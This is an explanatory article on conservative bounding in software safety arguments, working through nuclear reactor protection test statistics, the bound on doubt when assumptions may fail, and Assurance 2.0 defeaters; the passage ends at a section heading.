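# Conservative bounding in safety arguments: treating a claim as false when its assumptions fail

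## What is a safety argument, and how can it be doubted?

A safety argument uses reasoning, backed by tests, proofs or records, to show that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers depend on such arguments when they let software control something dangerous. Every safety argument rests on assumptions, which are statements it relies on without proof, and if one is false, the argument may not support its claim. In conservative bounding, the assessor takes the cautious approach of treating the claim as false whenever an assumption behind it is false.

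Protection software shuts down a nuclear reactor when a temperature or pressure goes out of range. It is idle most of the time, so counting its failures per year would be a poor way to measure its quality. Engineers instead rate it by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the plant needs it. If the pfd must be below one in a thousand, engineers might put the software through 4,603 simulated demands, see no failures, and report 99% confidence that the pfd is below that limit.

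Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, use this example to take a safety argument to pieces. It has a claim, some evidence and some assumptions:

- The claim, G, is that the pfd of the protection software is below one in a thousand.
- The evidence, E, is the run of 4,603 demands without a failure.
- The assumptions, A, are that the test demands are independent of one another and resemble the real ones, and that the test oracle misses no failure. The oracle is whatever judges each test result, whether a second program or a person with a checklist.

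The condition on the oracle comes from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The paper also says that "resemble" must mean that each test case is as likely to be selected in testing as it is in real operation.

A system whose pfd is exactly one in a thousand survives a single demand with probability 0.999 and n independent demands with probability 0.999^n, which first drops below 1% at n = 4,603. A worse system would be even less likely to survive that many. So if the engineers see 4,603 demands without a failure, either the pfd is below one in a thousand or they have seen something that had less than a 1% chance of happening.

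Strictly, this is a statement about how often bad systems pass, and turning it into a degree of belief about the system being tested requires a starting opinion. An assessor who began by thinking every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely (a pessimistic view, since it gives even odds that the system fails more often than it works) would reach 99% confidence after 4,602 clean demands, the figure that Bishop and colleagues give. The difference of one demand has no practical importance. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, the nuclear plant that EDF Energy runs in Britain now relies on statistical testing of this general kind.

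### Who writes a safety case, and who checks it

An argument like this one is normally part of a safety case, a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the British nuclear industry, the organisation responsible for the site, called the dutyholder, writes and owns the case. Its staff should also be the main readers, since the case contains the operating limits and maintenance requirements they work to. Independent reviewers check the case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may assess it too.

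The guide those inspectors use, ONR's *Safety cases*, describes a good case as a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, with assumptions and limitations stated along the way. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as a replacement for two older ones and part of an effort to make safety cases practical documents again instead of paperwork for the regulator. In a warning that bears directly on conservative bounding, the guide tells safety case writers to allow for uncertainty with appropriate conservatism, but not to let "undue over-conservatism or excessive pessimism" build up across the case.

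Regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, including Canada, China, Germany and the United Kingdom, maintain *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), their joint guidance on how to review reactor software.

All this work gives a good deal of assurance, but rarely certainty. Engineers could be certain of the pfd if they tested every situation the software might meet, but Bishop and colleagues think this is possible only in rare, specialised cases. Mathematical proof is unlikely to give certainty either. Bloomfield and Littlewood report a consensus that nobody should believe a claim of complete perfection for a system of even modest complexity. Assurance short of certainty already takes a lot of work. They cite a safety-critical system on the Paris RER railway with about 20,000 lines of code, whose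 safety assurance alone took 100 person-years.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Software can be given a probability of failure because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure or when those inputs will turn up. This is now widely accepted, but Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall a time when some software experts concluded that reliability figures for programs were meaningless, since a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Uncertainty about how the system will behave is called aleatory, and the pfd measures it. An assessor who knew that the pfd was exactly one in a thousand still could not say on which demand the system would fail.

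In practice the assessor does not know the pfd either. It may be one in ten thousand, or one in fifty if the tests were misleading. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about whether the assessment is right. With unlimited realistic tests and a perfect oracle, the engineers could in principle estimate the pfd as precisely as they liked. The epistemic uncertainty would then shrink towards zero, but the aleatory uncertainty would not change.

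People are not good at judging how much epistemic uncertainty they have. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a historical study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light and the charge on the electron. For more than a century, the physicists claimed more accuracy than they had achieved, despite independent laboratories, repeated experiments and peer review. Software engineers may be overconfident too, since few would claim to understand their programs better than physicists understand light.

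In the engineers' report, "one in a thousand" describes the system, while "99% confident" describes the assessor's belief about the system. The second number is a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief that obeys the ordinary rules of probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as the assessor's estimate of the probability that it is true, and doubt as one minus that number, so 99% confidence means 1% doubt. This definition is attractive because it lets assessors use test statistics and expert judgement in the same calculation, on the same scale.

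Its weakness is that two competent people can reach different numbers from the same file. In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, twelve experts assessed a safety function from a European nuclear research project. They heard a presentation, asked for further information, pooled what they had learned and discussed their decisions. Three of them still gave the system a very high failure rate, while the others were about 90% confident that its pfd was below one in a hundred. Twelve people are too few to show how experts in general behave, but the split shows that a confidence figure can depend on who gives it.

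Some authors would rather avoid numerical estimates because they think numbers convey a precision nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously. They note that before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates while their engineers had serious worries about the O-rings that nobody had quantified. But they also cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where readers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Words can mislead as badly as numbers, and a number at least lets a second assessor see what the first one believed. Without numbers, it is also hard to ask how much doubt about an assumption should lower confidence in the claim.

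### Three sources of doubt

The simplest reason to doubt the claim about the reactor software is too little evidence. We can calculate how large this doubt is and reduce it with more testing. After 1,000 clean demands, the calculation above would give about 63% confidence, and after 6,905 it would give 99.9%. A claim ten times stricter, a pfd below one in ten thousand, would need about 46,000 clean demands for 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that one failure alongside 6,635 successes would still support the original claim at 99% confidence.

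A false assumption is a different problem, because more testing of the same kind does not help. If the oracle cannot detect a shutdown that comes two seconds too late, it will pass late shutdowns in the next ten thousand demands just as it did in the first 4,603. There are also more assumptions than people usually write down. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, list ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim: the oracle may be faulty, the coverage may be poor, the testers may have departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version of the software, or something may have corrupted the results before anyone analysed them. The claim about the reactor depends on none of these things having happened. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, treats "the assumptions correctly describe the world" as a claim that needs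 an argument and evidence like any other.

Assessors must mostly use judgement to decide how confident to be in an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument from testing that assumes, without evidence, that the test oracle is correct. They give this assumption 92% confidence, compared with 99% for the correctness of the specification and 97% for the claim that the software passed its tests. They admit that such figures are "plucked from the air", but the ordering is plausible because a test oracle seldom gets as much scrutiny as the software under test.

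The third way to go wrong is faulty reasoning. Suppose the software handles 3,000 demands and then fails. The programmers repair it, the engineers run another 1,603 demands without failure, and someone adds the two runs together to get 4,603. Even though every test was realistic and the oracle missed nothing, the conclusion drawn from that total is unwarranted, because the first 3,000 demands tested a different program. Bloomfield and Littlewood leave flawed reasoning out of their model for simplicity, but say it could be added as a simple extension. One way to add it is to count "the reasoning is sound" as a further assumption. Hawkins and colleagues prefer to keep an argument's inferences separate from its context and its evidence, so that a reviewer has to ask about each of them. Separating them is better for finding mistakes, but for calculating with doubt, it is enough to let A stand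 for all the assumptions together, including the soundness of the reasoning. "Not A" then means that at least one of them is false.

### Splitting the doubt in two

The 1% doubt that the engineers reported is the doubt that remains if A is true. To get from there to their actual doubt in the claim they need the law of total probability. In words: the probability that the claim is false equals the probability that it is false when the assumptions are true, weighted by the probability that they are true, plus the probability that it is false when the assumptions are false, weighted by the probability that they are false. In symbols:

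P(not G) = P(not G given A) × P(A) + P(not G given not A) × P(not A)

All probabilities here are the assessor's after seeing the evidence E. The law divides the ways the claim could be false into two groups that do not overlap, and adds the probabilities of the two groups. It involves no pessimism or approximation.

The same law applies to a commuter who claims that she will be at work by nine, assuming the trains run to the timetable. They do on 90% of mornings, and she is then late 5% of the time. On the other 10%, there is a strike or a signal failure, and she is late 60% of the time. Her overall chance of being late is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.06 = 0.105, or 10.5%. More than half of her doubt about the claim comes from the 10% of mornings when the trains are disrupted.

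She can do this sum because she has lived through many disrupted mornings and knows roughly how they go. The reactor engineers lack one of the numbers they need. Say they are 95% confident in their assumptions. The doubt that remains when the assumptions are true then contributes at most 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, to the total, and the 0.01 comes from the test. The other part is 0.05 × P(not G given not A). The test gives no figure for that probability, because the calculation that produced the 0.01 assumed realistic demands and a perfect oracle. If the oracle could not detect late shutdowns, the software might still be excellent, or it might be late one time in twenty, and 4,603 passes from that oracle do not help anyone decide which.

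"Not A" also covers very different situations, which adds to the difficulty. The testers may have slightly over-represented one type of demand, in which case the claim is very probably still true. Or the oracle may have passed everything it was given, which would make the test worthless.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also consider an argument by proof. The claim is that the software contains no faults, the evidence is a successful mathematical verification, and the assumption is that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. If the assumption is true, the claim is certain, so the first product in the equation, the probability that the assumption is true and the claim false, is zero. All of the assessor's doubt is then in the second product, the probability that both are false, which the proof gives no information about.

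Industries have had to deal with a similar gap for decades, and have done so in different ways. Rushby applies the law to a related question, the chance that a system fails on a given demand, which he splits according to whether the system contains a fault. In early nuclear practice, as he reads it, people assumed that the software was faulty and relied on heavy testing to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in a thousand demands. The guidance for aircraft seems to him to take the opposite approach, treating a faulty system as certain to fail, so the argument depends entirely on showing that there are no faults.

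The reactor engineers have a measured figure for their doubt when the assumptions hold, and they have judged how likely the assumptions are to hold. They still need to choose a value for P(not G given not A).

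## How is the bound derived, and when does it hold?

The engineers can avoid estimating P(not G given not A) by setting it to 1, the largest possible probability. They then count the claim as false whenever an assumption is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood do this in their 2004 paper. They had presented an earlier version at a conference as *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003).

The step is easiest to follow in the argument by proof, which assumes that the formal specification is right. With the evidence E written in, the law of total probability reads:

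P(not G given E) = P(not G given E, A) × P(A given E) + P(not G given E, not A) × P(not A given E)

For a proof, the first product is zero. In the second product, replacing P(not G given E, not A) with 1 can only make the result larger or leave it the same. So:

P(not G given E) ≤ P(not A given E)

Doubt about the claim can be no greater than doubt about the assumption. An engineer who is 97% sure that the specification is correct can be at least 97% sure that the software has no faults, without having to judge what happens if the specification is wrong.

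A statistical test leaves some doubt even when every assumption is true. Call that doubt α (alpha). For the 4,603 clean demands it is 0.01. The same replacement now gives:

P(not G given E) ≤ α × P(A given E) + P(not A given E)

In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the engineers are 99% confident in their assumptions, so the conservative bound is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199. If they had no doubt about the assumptions, it would be 0.01, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions nearly doubles the limit on their doubt about the claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe this as roughly halving confidence, but explain in a footnote that they mean doubt has doubled. Confidence in the ordinary sense falls only from 99% to about 98%.

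For the engineers who were 95% confident in their assumptions, the probability that the claim is false is at most 0.0095 + 0.05 = 0.0595, so they can be at least 94% confident that the pfd is below one in a thousand.

The formula can also be written as α + (1 − α) × P(not A given E). When α is small, doubt about the assumptions therefore raises the bound by almost the same amount. With α at 0.01, each extra percentage point of doubt adds 0.99 of a percentage point to the bound.

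### Why a later paper has 4,602 demands

Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. The lower figure is for an assessor with a uniform prior, a starting opinion that treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Littlewood and Wright (1997) derive both figures in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The problem came up in discussions about a real reactor, where the utility had offered to show the regulator that its protection software met a pfd of one in a thousand. The parties settled on 5,000 simulated demands with no failures, slightly more than the calculation requires.

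Under that prior, the assessor's probability that the pfd is above p after n clean demands is (1 − p)^(n+1). The chance that a system with a pfd of p survives n demands is (1 − p)^n, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean demand. Littlewood and Wright prove that the two methods always differ by one demand, even if the test includes failures. With one failure, the totals are 6,636 and 6,635.

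The two calculations differ by only one demand, but only the one that starts from a prior gives the α that the bound needs. That α is the assessor's probability that the claim is false, given a clean test and true assumptions. The other calculation gives the chance that a system with a pfd of one in a thousand would pass the test. With a uniform prior the two numbers are almost equal, so Bloomfield and Littlewood can use 0.01 in the formula. An assessor with a different prior would have a different α after the same 4,603 demands.

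### What more testing cannot do

More failure-free demands make α smaller but don't change the second term of the bound. The table shows how the bound changes if the engineers continue testing while their doubt about the assumptions stays the same.

| Clean demands | Doubt if the assumptions are true (α) | Bound with 1% doubt about the assumptions | Bound with 5% doubt about the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
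| 1,000 | 37% | 37.4% | 39.9% |
| 4,603 | 1% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 6,905 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 5.09% |
| 9,206 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

With 1% doubt about the assumptions, lengthening the test from 4,603 to 6,905 demands lowers the bound by almost a percentage point. Another 2,301 demands lower it by less than a tenth of a point, and it never falls below P(not A given E), however long the test is.

This can make a target impossible to reach. Engineers with a 1% doubt about their assumptions cannot use the bound to claim 99% confidence in the pfd, even after a million clean demands, because that doubt is already as large as the total doubt the claim allows. If they could halve it to 0.5%, about 5,290 clean demands would be enough. At some point, then, checking the oracle becomes more useful than running another thousand tests.

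In the argument by proof, the bound equals the doubt about the assumption from the start. Verifying the same program again with a second tool does not lower the bound, although carefully reviewing the specification might. Bloomfield and Littlewood see this limit as one reason engineers add a second argument that rests on different assumptions.

### The case for the worst-case value

A value of 1 would be strange as a belief. If the engineers learned that their oracle had missed one kind of late shutdown, they would investigate rather than conclude that the software certainly fails more than once in a thousand demands.

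The inequality holds whatever the unknown term is, because no probability is greater than 1. Assessors therefore don't have to believe that the claim is false whenever its assumptions fail. They can accept it whether they think a faulty oracle would hardly matter or would be fatal to the claim. The bound also doesn't require the claim and the assumptions to be independent, which they usually aren't.

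The bound is also the lowest limit that anyone can justify from the same two numbers. A limit of 0.015, for example, would be too low for an assessor who has α at 0.01 and a 1% doubt about the assumptions, and who believes that a false assumption would make the claim false. That assessor's doubt about the claim is 0.0199. The engineers need more information to justify a lower limit.

That information is hard to get. An assessor who wanted to use 0.2 instead of 1 would have to explain why the claim survives in 80% of the cases where an assumption fails, even though "not A" covers everything from a slightly unbalanced set of test demands to an oracle that passes everything. That explanation would rest on further assumptions, and someone would have to judge how likely those were to be true. Bloomfield and colleagues faced a similar choice when they turned an expert's doubt about a pfd into a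 probability of failure, and they assigned the doubt to the worst possible pfd. They note that an assessor could instead argue that the estimate can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100, but they consider such arguments harder to defend.

Another argument for assuming the worst case is that a claim should get no credit for being true by luck. If the oracle was broken and the software happens to be excellent, the claim is true, but the test did nothing to show it. With the value set to 1, the assessor gives no credit in such cases.

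The assessor may have good reasons outside the test to expect sound software, such as a development team with a long and successful record. Those reasons still apply if the oracle turns out to be faulty, so the software's soundness would not be a matter of luck. Setting the value to 1 ignores them, which is one source of slack (the amount by which the bound exceeds the assessor's actual doubt). The better justification for using 1 is practical. If the bound is already low enough for the decision, nobody needs to argue about what a false assumption would do.

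### Use the doubt that remains after the test

Bloomfield and Littlewood write the weights in their formula as P(A) and P(not A), without conditioning on E. This is correct if the test result doesn't change the assessor's confidence in the assumptions. Often it should, because a broken oracle makes a clean test more likely.

Suppose the engineers have a 1% doubt about the oracle before the test. A broken oracle will pass everything, and if the oracle is sound, they give the software a 50% chance of passing. Among 1,000 projects like theirs, ten have a broken oracle, and all ten report a clean test. The other 990 have a sound oracle, and 495 of them report a clean test. Ten of the 505 clean tests therefore come from a broken oracle. So after seeing a clean test, the engineers should almost double their doubt about the oracle, from 1% to 10/505, or about 1.98%.

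The bound is then 0.01 × 0.9802 + 0.0198 = 0.0296. If the engineers had used their original 1%, they would have got 0.0199 and wrongly called it an upper limit, because their doubt in the claim could be about 50% higher.

In general, Bayes' theorem gives the doubt after the test:

P(not A given E) = P(E given not A) × P(not A) / P(E)

P(E given not A) is at most 1, so the new doubt is at most the old doubt divided by P(E), the probability the engineers gave to a clean test beforehand. If they thought a clean test was 90% likely, a doubt of 1% can rise to no more than about 1.1%, and they can safely ignore the correction. If they thought it was 10% likely, the same doubt could rise to 10%. A surprising clean result should therefore make them question more strongly whether the test was working.

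The uniform prior behind the figure of 4,602 is a poor description of what engineers believe when software reaches final testing. It implies that a system has only one chance in 4,603 of surviving that many demands under a sound oracle, and few people would pay for a test they thought so unlikely to succeed. The prior also affects how an assessor should judge the oracle. Suppose someone who holds it starts with a 1% doubt about the oracle and assumes a broken oracle would pass everything. After a clean test, they should be about 98% sure that the oracle was broken, and the bound would also be about 98%. The uniform prior is convenient for calculating α, but an assessor who uses it for that and ignores it when judging the oracle is relying on two incompatible opinions.

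Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, give a much more dramatic example. Their Bayesian belief network, a probability model, links uncertain facts such as whether the oracle is correct, whether the specification is correct and how often the software fails. In one case, an imaginary expert begins 99.6% confident that the pfd is below one in a thousand, with about 0.6% doubt that the oracle is correct. Although the software then handles 17,921 test demands without a failure, the expert's confidence in the claim drops to 66.8% and the doubt about the oracle rises to 47%.

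This happens because the expert began by expecting software built to a correct specification to typically have a pfd of about four in ten thousand, which means roughly seven failures in a test of that length. A test with no failures is therefore suspicious, and an oracle that misses failures would explain it. The expert also believed that a faulty oracle tends to go with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with bad software, so doubt about the oracle lowers the expert's confidence in the software.

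An expert who put the original 0.6% into the bound would get a limit of about 0.6%, because such a long clean run leaves almost no doubt if the oracle is sound. The actual doubt in the model is 33%, more than fifty times that limit. The bound holds if the expert uses the updated figure of 47%.

A successful proof can lower confidence in the same way. In another of their cases, the expert expected fewer than one program in a thousand to pass verification against a correct specification, and every program to pass against an incorrect one. A successful verification therefore raises the doubt about the specification from 0.03% to 23%, and confidence in the claim falls from 99.97% to 77%.

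Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search and do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs. They also assume that a faulty oracle passes everything, whereas an oracle that missed late shutdowns would probably still notice if the reactor did not shut down at all. So a collapse on this scale is unlikely in practice. The smaller correction in the example with 505 clean tests is much easier to believe, and still large enough to matter when the engineers are trying to show 98% or 99% confidence.

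A clean test can also lower the engineers' doubt about the assumption. It should do so if they worry that the oracle raises false alarms or that the simulated demands are harsher than real ones, because either problem would make a clean test less likely.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The bound accounts for doubt only about the assumptions the assessor has included in A, and it is easy to leave one out. Bloomfield and Littlewood's list for the reactor test omits the oracle, while Bishop and colleagues include the oracle but omit independence. Littlewood and Wright's 2007 model includes doubt about the oracle but treats the demands as perfectly representative, a simplification they call unrealistic. Overlapping groups of specialists wrote these papers about one of the simplest tests in the field, and a real safety case has many more assumptions that an assessor could miss.

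Omitting an assumption from A makes the first term of the bound wrong. The calculation of α = 0.01 depends on a sound oracle. If A does not mention the oracle, then "A is true" includes cases where the demands were realistic but the oracle could not detect failures. The doubt in those cases may be far more than 0.01. The engineers can still calculate 0.0199, but that number is no longer an upper limit on their doubt.

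In their example, Bloomfield and Rushby had only 92% confidence in the test oracle. If the reactor engineers had the same confidence in their own oracle, adding it to A would raise the bound from about 2% to at least 8.9%.

The engineers' 99% confidence also depends on the report including every attempt at the test, an assumption few people would think to write down. As Littlewood and Wright pointed out in 1997, a faulty system will eventually pass if someone keeps putting it through the same test. Software with a pfd of exactly one in a thousand has a 1% chance of surviving 4,603 demands, but over a hundred attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is about 63%.

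Repairing the software adds another assumption. Littlewood and Wright propose a rule for software that fails during the test and is then repaired. If it fails on demand 3,000, it must then handle another 3,635 demands without failure, for a total of 6,635, the number their calculation requires after one failure. This is stricter than continuing only to demand 4,602, but they acknowledge that it does not allow for a repair that introduces a new fault and makes the software worse. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore include the quality of the repair in A.

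The calculation itself may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues count errors in implementing a statistical model as one source of doubt, since the model may run on complicated software. Breaking a large argument into smaller pieces does not necessarily help. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, warns that people who divide a complex model into manageable parts may add assumptions without noticing, or use the same quantity in slightly different ways in different parts.

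Reviewers can challenge an assumption only if it is stated. Littlewood and Wright (1997) state their assumption that demands are independent. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation but defend it for a reactor, where real demands are likely to be far apart in time and the system may well retain nothing from the previous demand after a shutdown and restart. A reviewer who knows the plant can check whether that is true.

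The engineers could also add a catch-all assumption, "nothing else is wrong with this argument", and assign it some doubt. The figure will be partly a guess, because they have no evidence about problems they have not thought of. But leaving the assumption out amounts to giving it zero doubt, which is harder to believe than almost any other figure.

### Experts who are too sure of themselves

Even with a complete list of assumptions, someone has to decide how much to doubt them, and people tend to doubt them too little. For example, Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), which Bloomfield and Littlewood cite, compared the uncertainties physicists had reported with their actual errors and found that the physicists were overconfident.

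A physicist can reduce random error by repeating a measurement, just as an engineer can reduce α by running more tests. Repetition does not remove a systematic error, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument, because the same error affects every reading. Henrion and Fischhoff point out that physicists must judge subjectively how large such errors might be. Engineers must make a similar judgement about how far to trust an oracle.

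Henrion and Fischhoff also found that their results resembled those of psychological research on overconfidence. In typical experiments, people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity. The true value should fall outside the range 2% of the time, but it does so between 20% and 45% of the time.

More recent evidence covers a much wider range of subjects. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories in fields from chemistry to toxicology. He looked at how far measurements of the same quantity disagreed, relative to their stated uncertainties. If errors followed a bell curve, two results would differ by at least five times the stated uncertainty in fewer than one comparison in a million. Disagreements that large were up to 100,000 times more common.

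These studies give good reason to think that the engineers should raise their 1%, but they do not show how much to add. None of the people studied were judging test oracles, and stating a range for the speed of light is a different task from stating the probability that an oracle works. If the engineers say 1% when 5% would be right, they will report a limit of 0.0199 instead of 0.0595. Slack in the bound may cover the error if false assumptions seldom make the claim false, but the engineers would not know whether it had.

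Strigini argues that nobody should trust an expert's judgement without a specific reason, such as relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He observes that assurance cases do not usually include such support, and he doubts that it would be available in many important applications. He also notes that people judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they reason in the abstract. So it may be better to ask an expert how many of the last fifty test oracles missed a failure than to ask for a percentage.

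If no such record exists, the engineers can still round their estimates up. The bound rises with both α and the doubt about the assumptions, so overestimating either one makes the bound more conservative. Engineers who cannot agree whether their doubt about the assumptions is 1% or 5% can use 5%. Their doubt in the claim is then at most 5.95%, provided the right figure is no higher than 5%.

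## What does the pessimistic assumption cost?

The bound has a 1 where the engineers have no estimate for P(not G given E, not A), the probability that the claim is false if an assumption is false. Call that probability q. An assessor who knew q could calculate their actual doubt about the claim:

actual doubt = α × P(A given E) + q × P(not A given E)

The bound has the same first term, but its second term has 1 in place of q. Subtracting the actual doubt from the bound gives the slack:

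slack = (1 − q) × P(not A given E) = P(G and not A given E)

The pessimistic assumption overstates the doubt in a claim by exactly the probability that the claim is true although an assumption is false. The commuter claims she will be at work by nine. The trains are disrupted on 10% of mornings, and on 40% of those she arrives on time anyway. Counting her as late on every disrupted morning therefore adds 4 percentage points to the doubt in her claim, raising it from 10.5% to 14.5%.

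Now suppose the reactor engineers have a 10% doubt about their assumptions, and q is 0.1. Among 10,000 projects like theirs, 9,000 have true assumptions, and the claim is false in 90 of them. The other 1,000 have a false assumption, and the claim is false in 100 of them. The actual doubt is therefore 190 in 10,000, or 1.9%. The bound treats the claim as false in all 1,000 projects with a false assumption, so it comes to 1,090 in 10,000, or 10.9%. The difference is the 900 projects whose software meets its target even though an assumption failed.

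The table gives the slack for other values, with α at 0.01 throughout.

| Doubt about the assumptions | q | Bound | Actual doubt | Slack (percentage points) | Bound divided by actual doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.99% | 1.09% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.99% | 1.49% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 5.95% | 1.45% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10.9% | 1.9% | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 5.0 | 1.8 |

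The slack can't be larger than the doubt about the assumptions. Engineers with a 1% doubt lose at most one percentage point of confidence, which may not matter to them. If their doubt is 10% and the claim has a 10% chance of being false when the assumptions fail (q = 0.1), they lose nine points, and most of the 10.9% doubt they report is slack.

Longer testing lowers α, which makes the bound larger relative to the actual doubt. If the doubt about the assumptions stays at 10% and q at 0.1, the bound is 5.7 times the actual doubt when α is 1%, 9.3 times when α is 0.1%, and 9.9 times when α is 0.01%. As α approaches zero, only the terms for failed assumptions remain, and the ratio approaches 1/q, which here is 10. For a proof, α is already zero. If an engineer is 97% sure of the specification and thinks that one specification error in five leads to a real fault, the actual doubt is 0.6% and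 the bound is 3%.

These figures keep q fixed as the test gets longer, which is correct if the oracle cannot detect a certain kind of failure. If the only problem is slightly unbalanced test demands, a longer test without failures is still some evidence that the software is good, so q falls and the slack grows.

With the bound, engineers who have a 1% doubt about their assumptions can never reach 99% confidence, however many clean demands they run. If they could justify a q of 0.1, about 4,700 clean demands would be enough, only about 100 more than in the original test.

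### Unsupported claims and false claims

Suppose the engineers discover that their oracle could not detect late shutdowns. They have lost their reason for believing that the pfd is below one in a thousand, but they have no new reason for believing that it is higher. By contrast, if the oracle were sound and the software failed 20 times in 4,603 demands, they would have evidence against the claim.

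*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for writing safety cases that includes this difference. In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. Each step of reasoning is an implication, so a claim is true if all its premises are true, but becomes unsupported if one of them is false.

Concluding that a claim is false because its assumptions fail would be a logical fallacy called denying the antecedent. "If the trains run on time, she will be at work by nine" may be a good rule, but it does not follow that she will be late whenever they don't.

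Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 record their objections in the safety case as "defeaters", which are either exploratory or exact. An exploratory defeater raises a doubt about part of the argument, for example "the oracle may miss late shutdowns". If investigation confirms it, the affected claim becomes unsupported, and the engineers have to repair the argument and perhaps the system. An exact defeater directly negates a claim, for example "the pfd is not below one in a thousand", so the claim is false if investigation confirms the defeater.

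An assessor who sets q to 1 treats every failed assumption as a confirmed exact defeater, although most objections to a safety case are exploratory. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has fitted a new light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that any of the three might work today but fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers the objection about the bulb, but nobody has checked the switch or the wiring. The claim that the light is OK is therefore unsupported, even though the light may still work for twenty years.

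A false premise sometimes makes the claim false. For example, the claim "The software contains no faults" might rest on the premises that module one contains no faults and that module two contains none. If these are the only modules and no fault can arise from their interaction, the premises together are equivalent to the claim, so a fault in either module makes the claim false. Then q is 1 and the bound is exact.

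The wording of the claim matters too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then "unsupported" means much the same as "false" to an outsider, because a broken argument doesn't establish anything. So a regulator who wants to know whether the engineers have made their case loses nothing by setting q to 1, but should not read the result as the probability that the software is bad.

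In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby keep the same three values and calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound. An unsupported claim gets no probability, and the engineers have to fix the argument. This avoids confusing "unsupported" with "false", but it doesn't provide the probability that an apparently sound argument has a false assumption.

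### Assumptions that are almost certainly false

The bound is loosest when an assumption is almost certainly false but its falsity hardly matters. Engineers routinely make such assumptions. For example, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists conditions for statistical testing, the first of which is that test demands have the same distribution as demands in real operation, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017).

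Taken literally, the pessimistic assumption makes the bound useless. A reactor's protection system may have to respond to dozens of different events, and no set of tests will match the share of each one exactly. An honest assessor would have to be nearly 100% sure that the tests don't match, so the bound on doubt about the claim would be nearly 100% too. Yet if the tests over-represent one common event by half a percent, the engineers' doubt about the claim will hardly differ from the original 1%.

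In practice, engineers who say they are 99% confident in this assumption mean that the match is close enough, but the usual calculation of α requires an exact match. If they put their 99% into the bound, its two terms depend on different assumptions, and the result may not be an upper limit. They can fix this by stating how close the match has to be and supporting a claim that holds for any match at least that close.

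Bishop and Povyakalo divide the demands into types. Type i makes up a share p_i of real demands and is tested n_i times, and the software fails on it with probability f_i. The pfd is the sum of p_i × f_i over all types, and the chance that the software passes every test is at most e^(−Σ n_i f_i). For that chance to be at least α, the sum of n_i × f_i can be no more than ln(1/α), which is about 4.6 when α is 1%.

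The 4.6 works like a budget for hidden failures. To make the pfd as high as possible without giving the test too good a chance of exposing the failures, we would put them all in the type of demand that is most common in real use relative to the number of tests it received. That gives an upper limit:

pfd ≤ S × ln(1/α) / N

N is the total number of tests. S is the largest value, across all types, of a type's share of real demands divided by its share of the tests. If the shares match, S is 1 and the limit after 4,603 clean demands is one in a thousand, as before.

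The engineers can now replace the impossible assumption with a believable one, such as "no type of demand is more than 10% more common in operation than in the test". S is then at most 1.1, and they need about 5,070 clean demands instead of 4,603. The 5,000 demands simulated for the protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, would allow an S of about 1.08. If the engineers are 98% sure that the mismatch is within their tolerance, and everything else about the test is sound, the bound is about 3%.

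Bloomfield and Littlewood expected a weaker assumption to be easier to believe but to require more evidence for the same confidence. Here, the bound becomes useful after about 460 more tests.

As with the original 4,603 demands, an assessor needs a prior to turn this limit into the α in the bound. The limit also depends on the assumptions that the test demands within each type are representative of real ones and that the list of types is complete. The engineers should include their doubts about both assumptions.

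### A small mismatch can matter a lot

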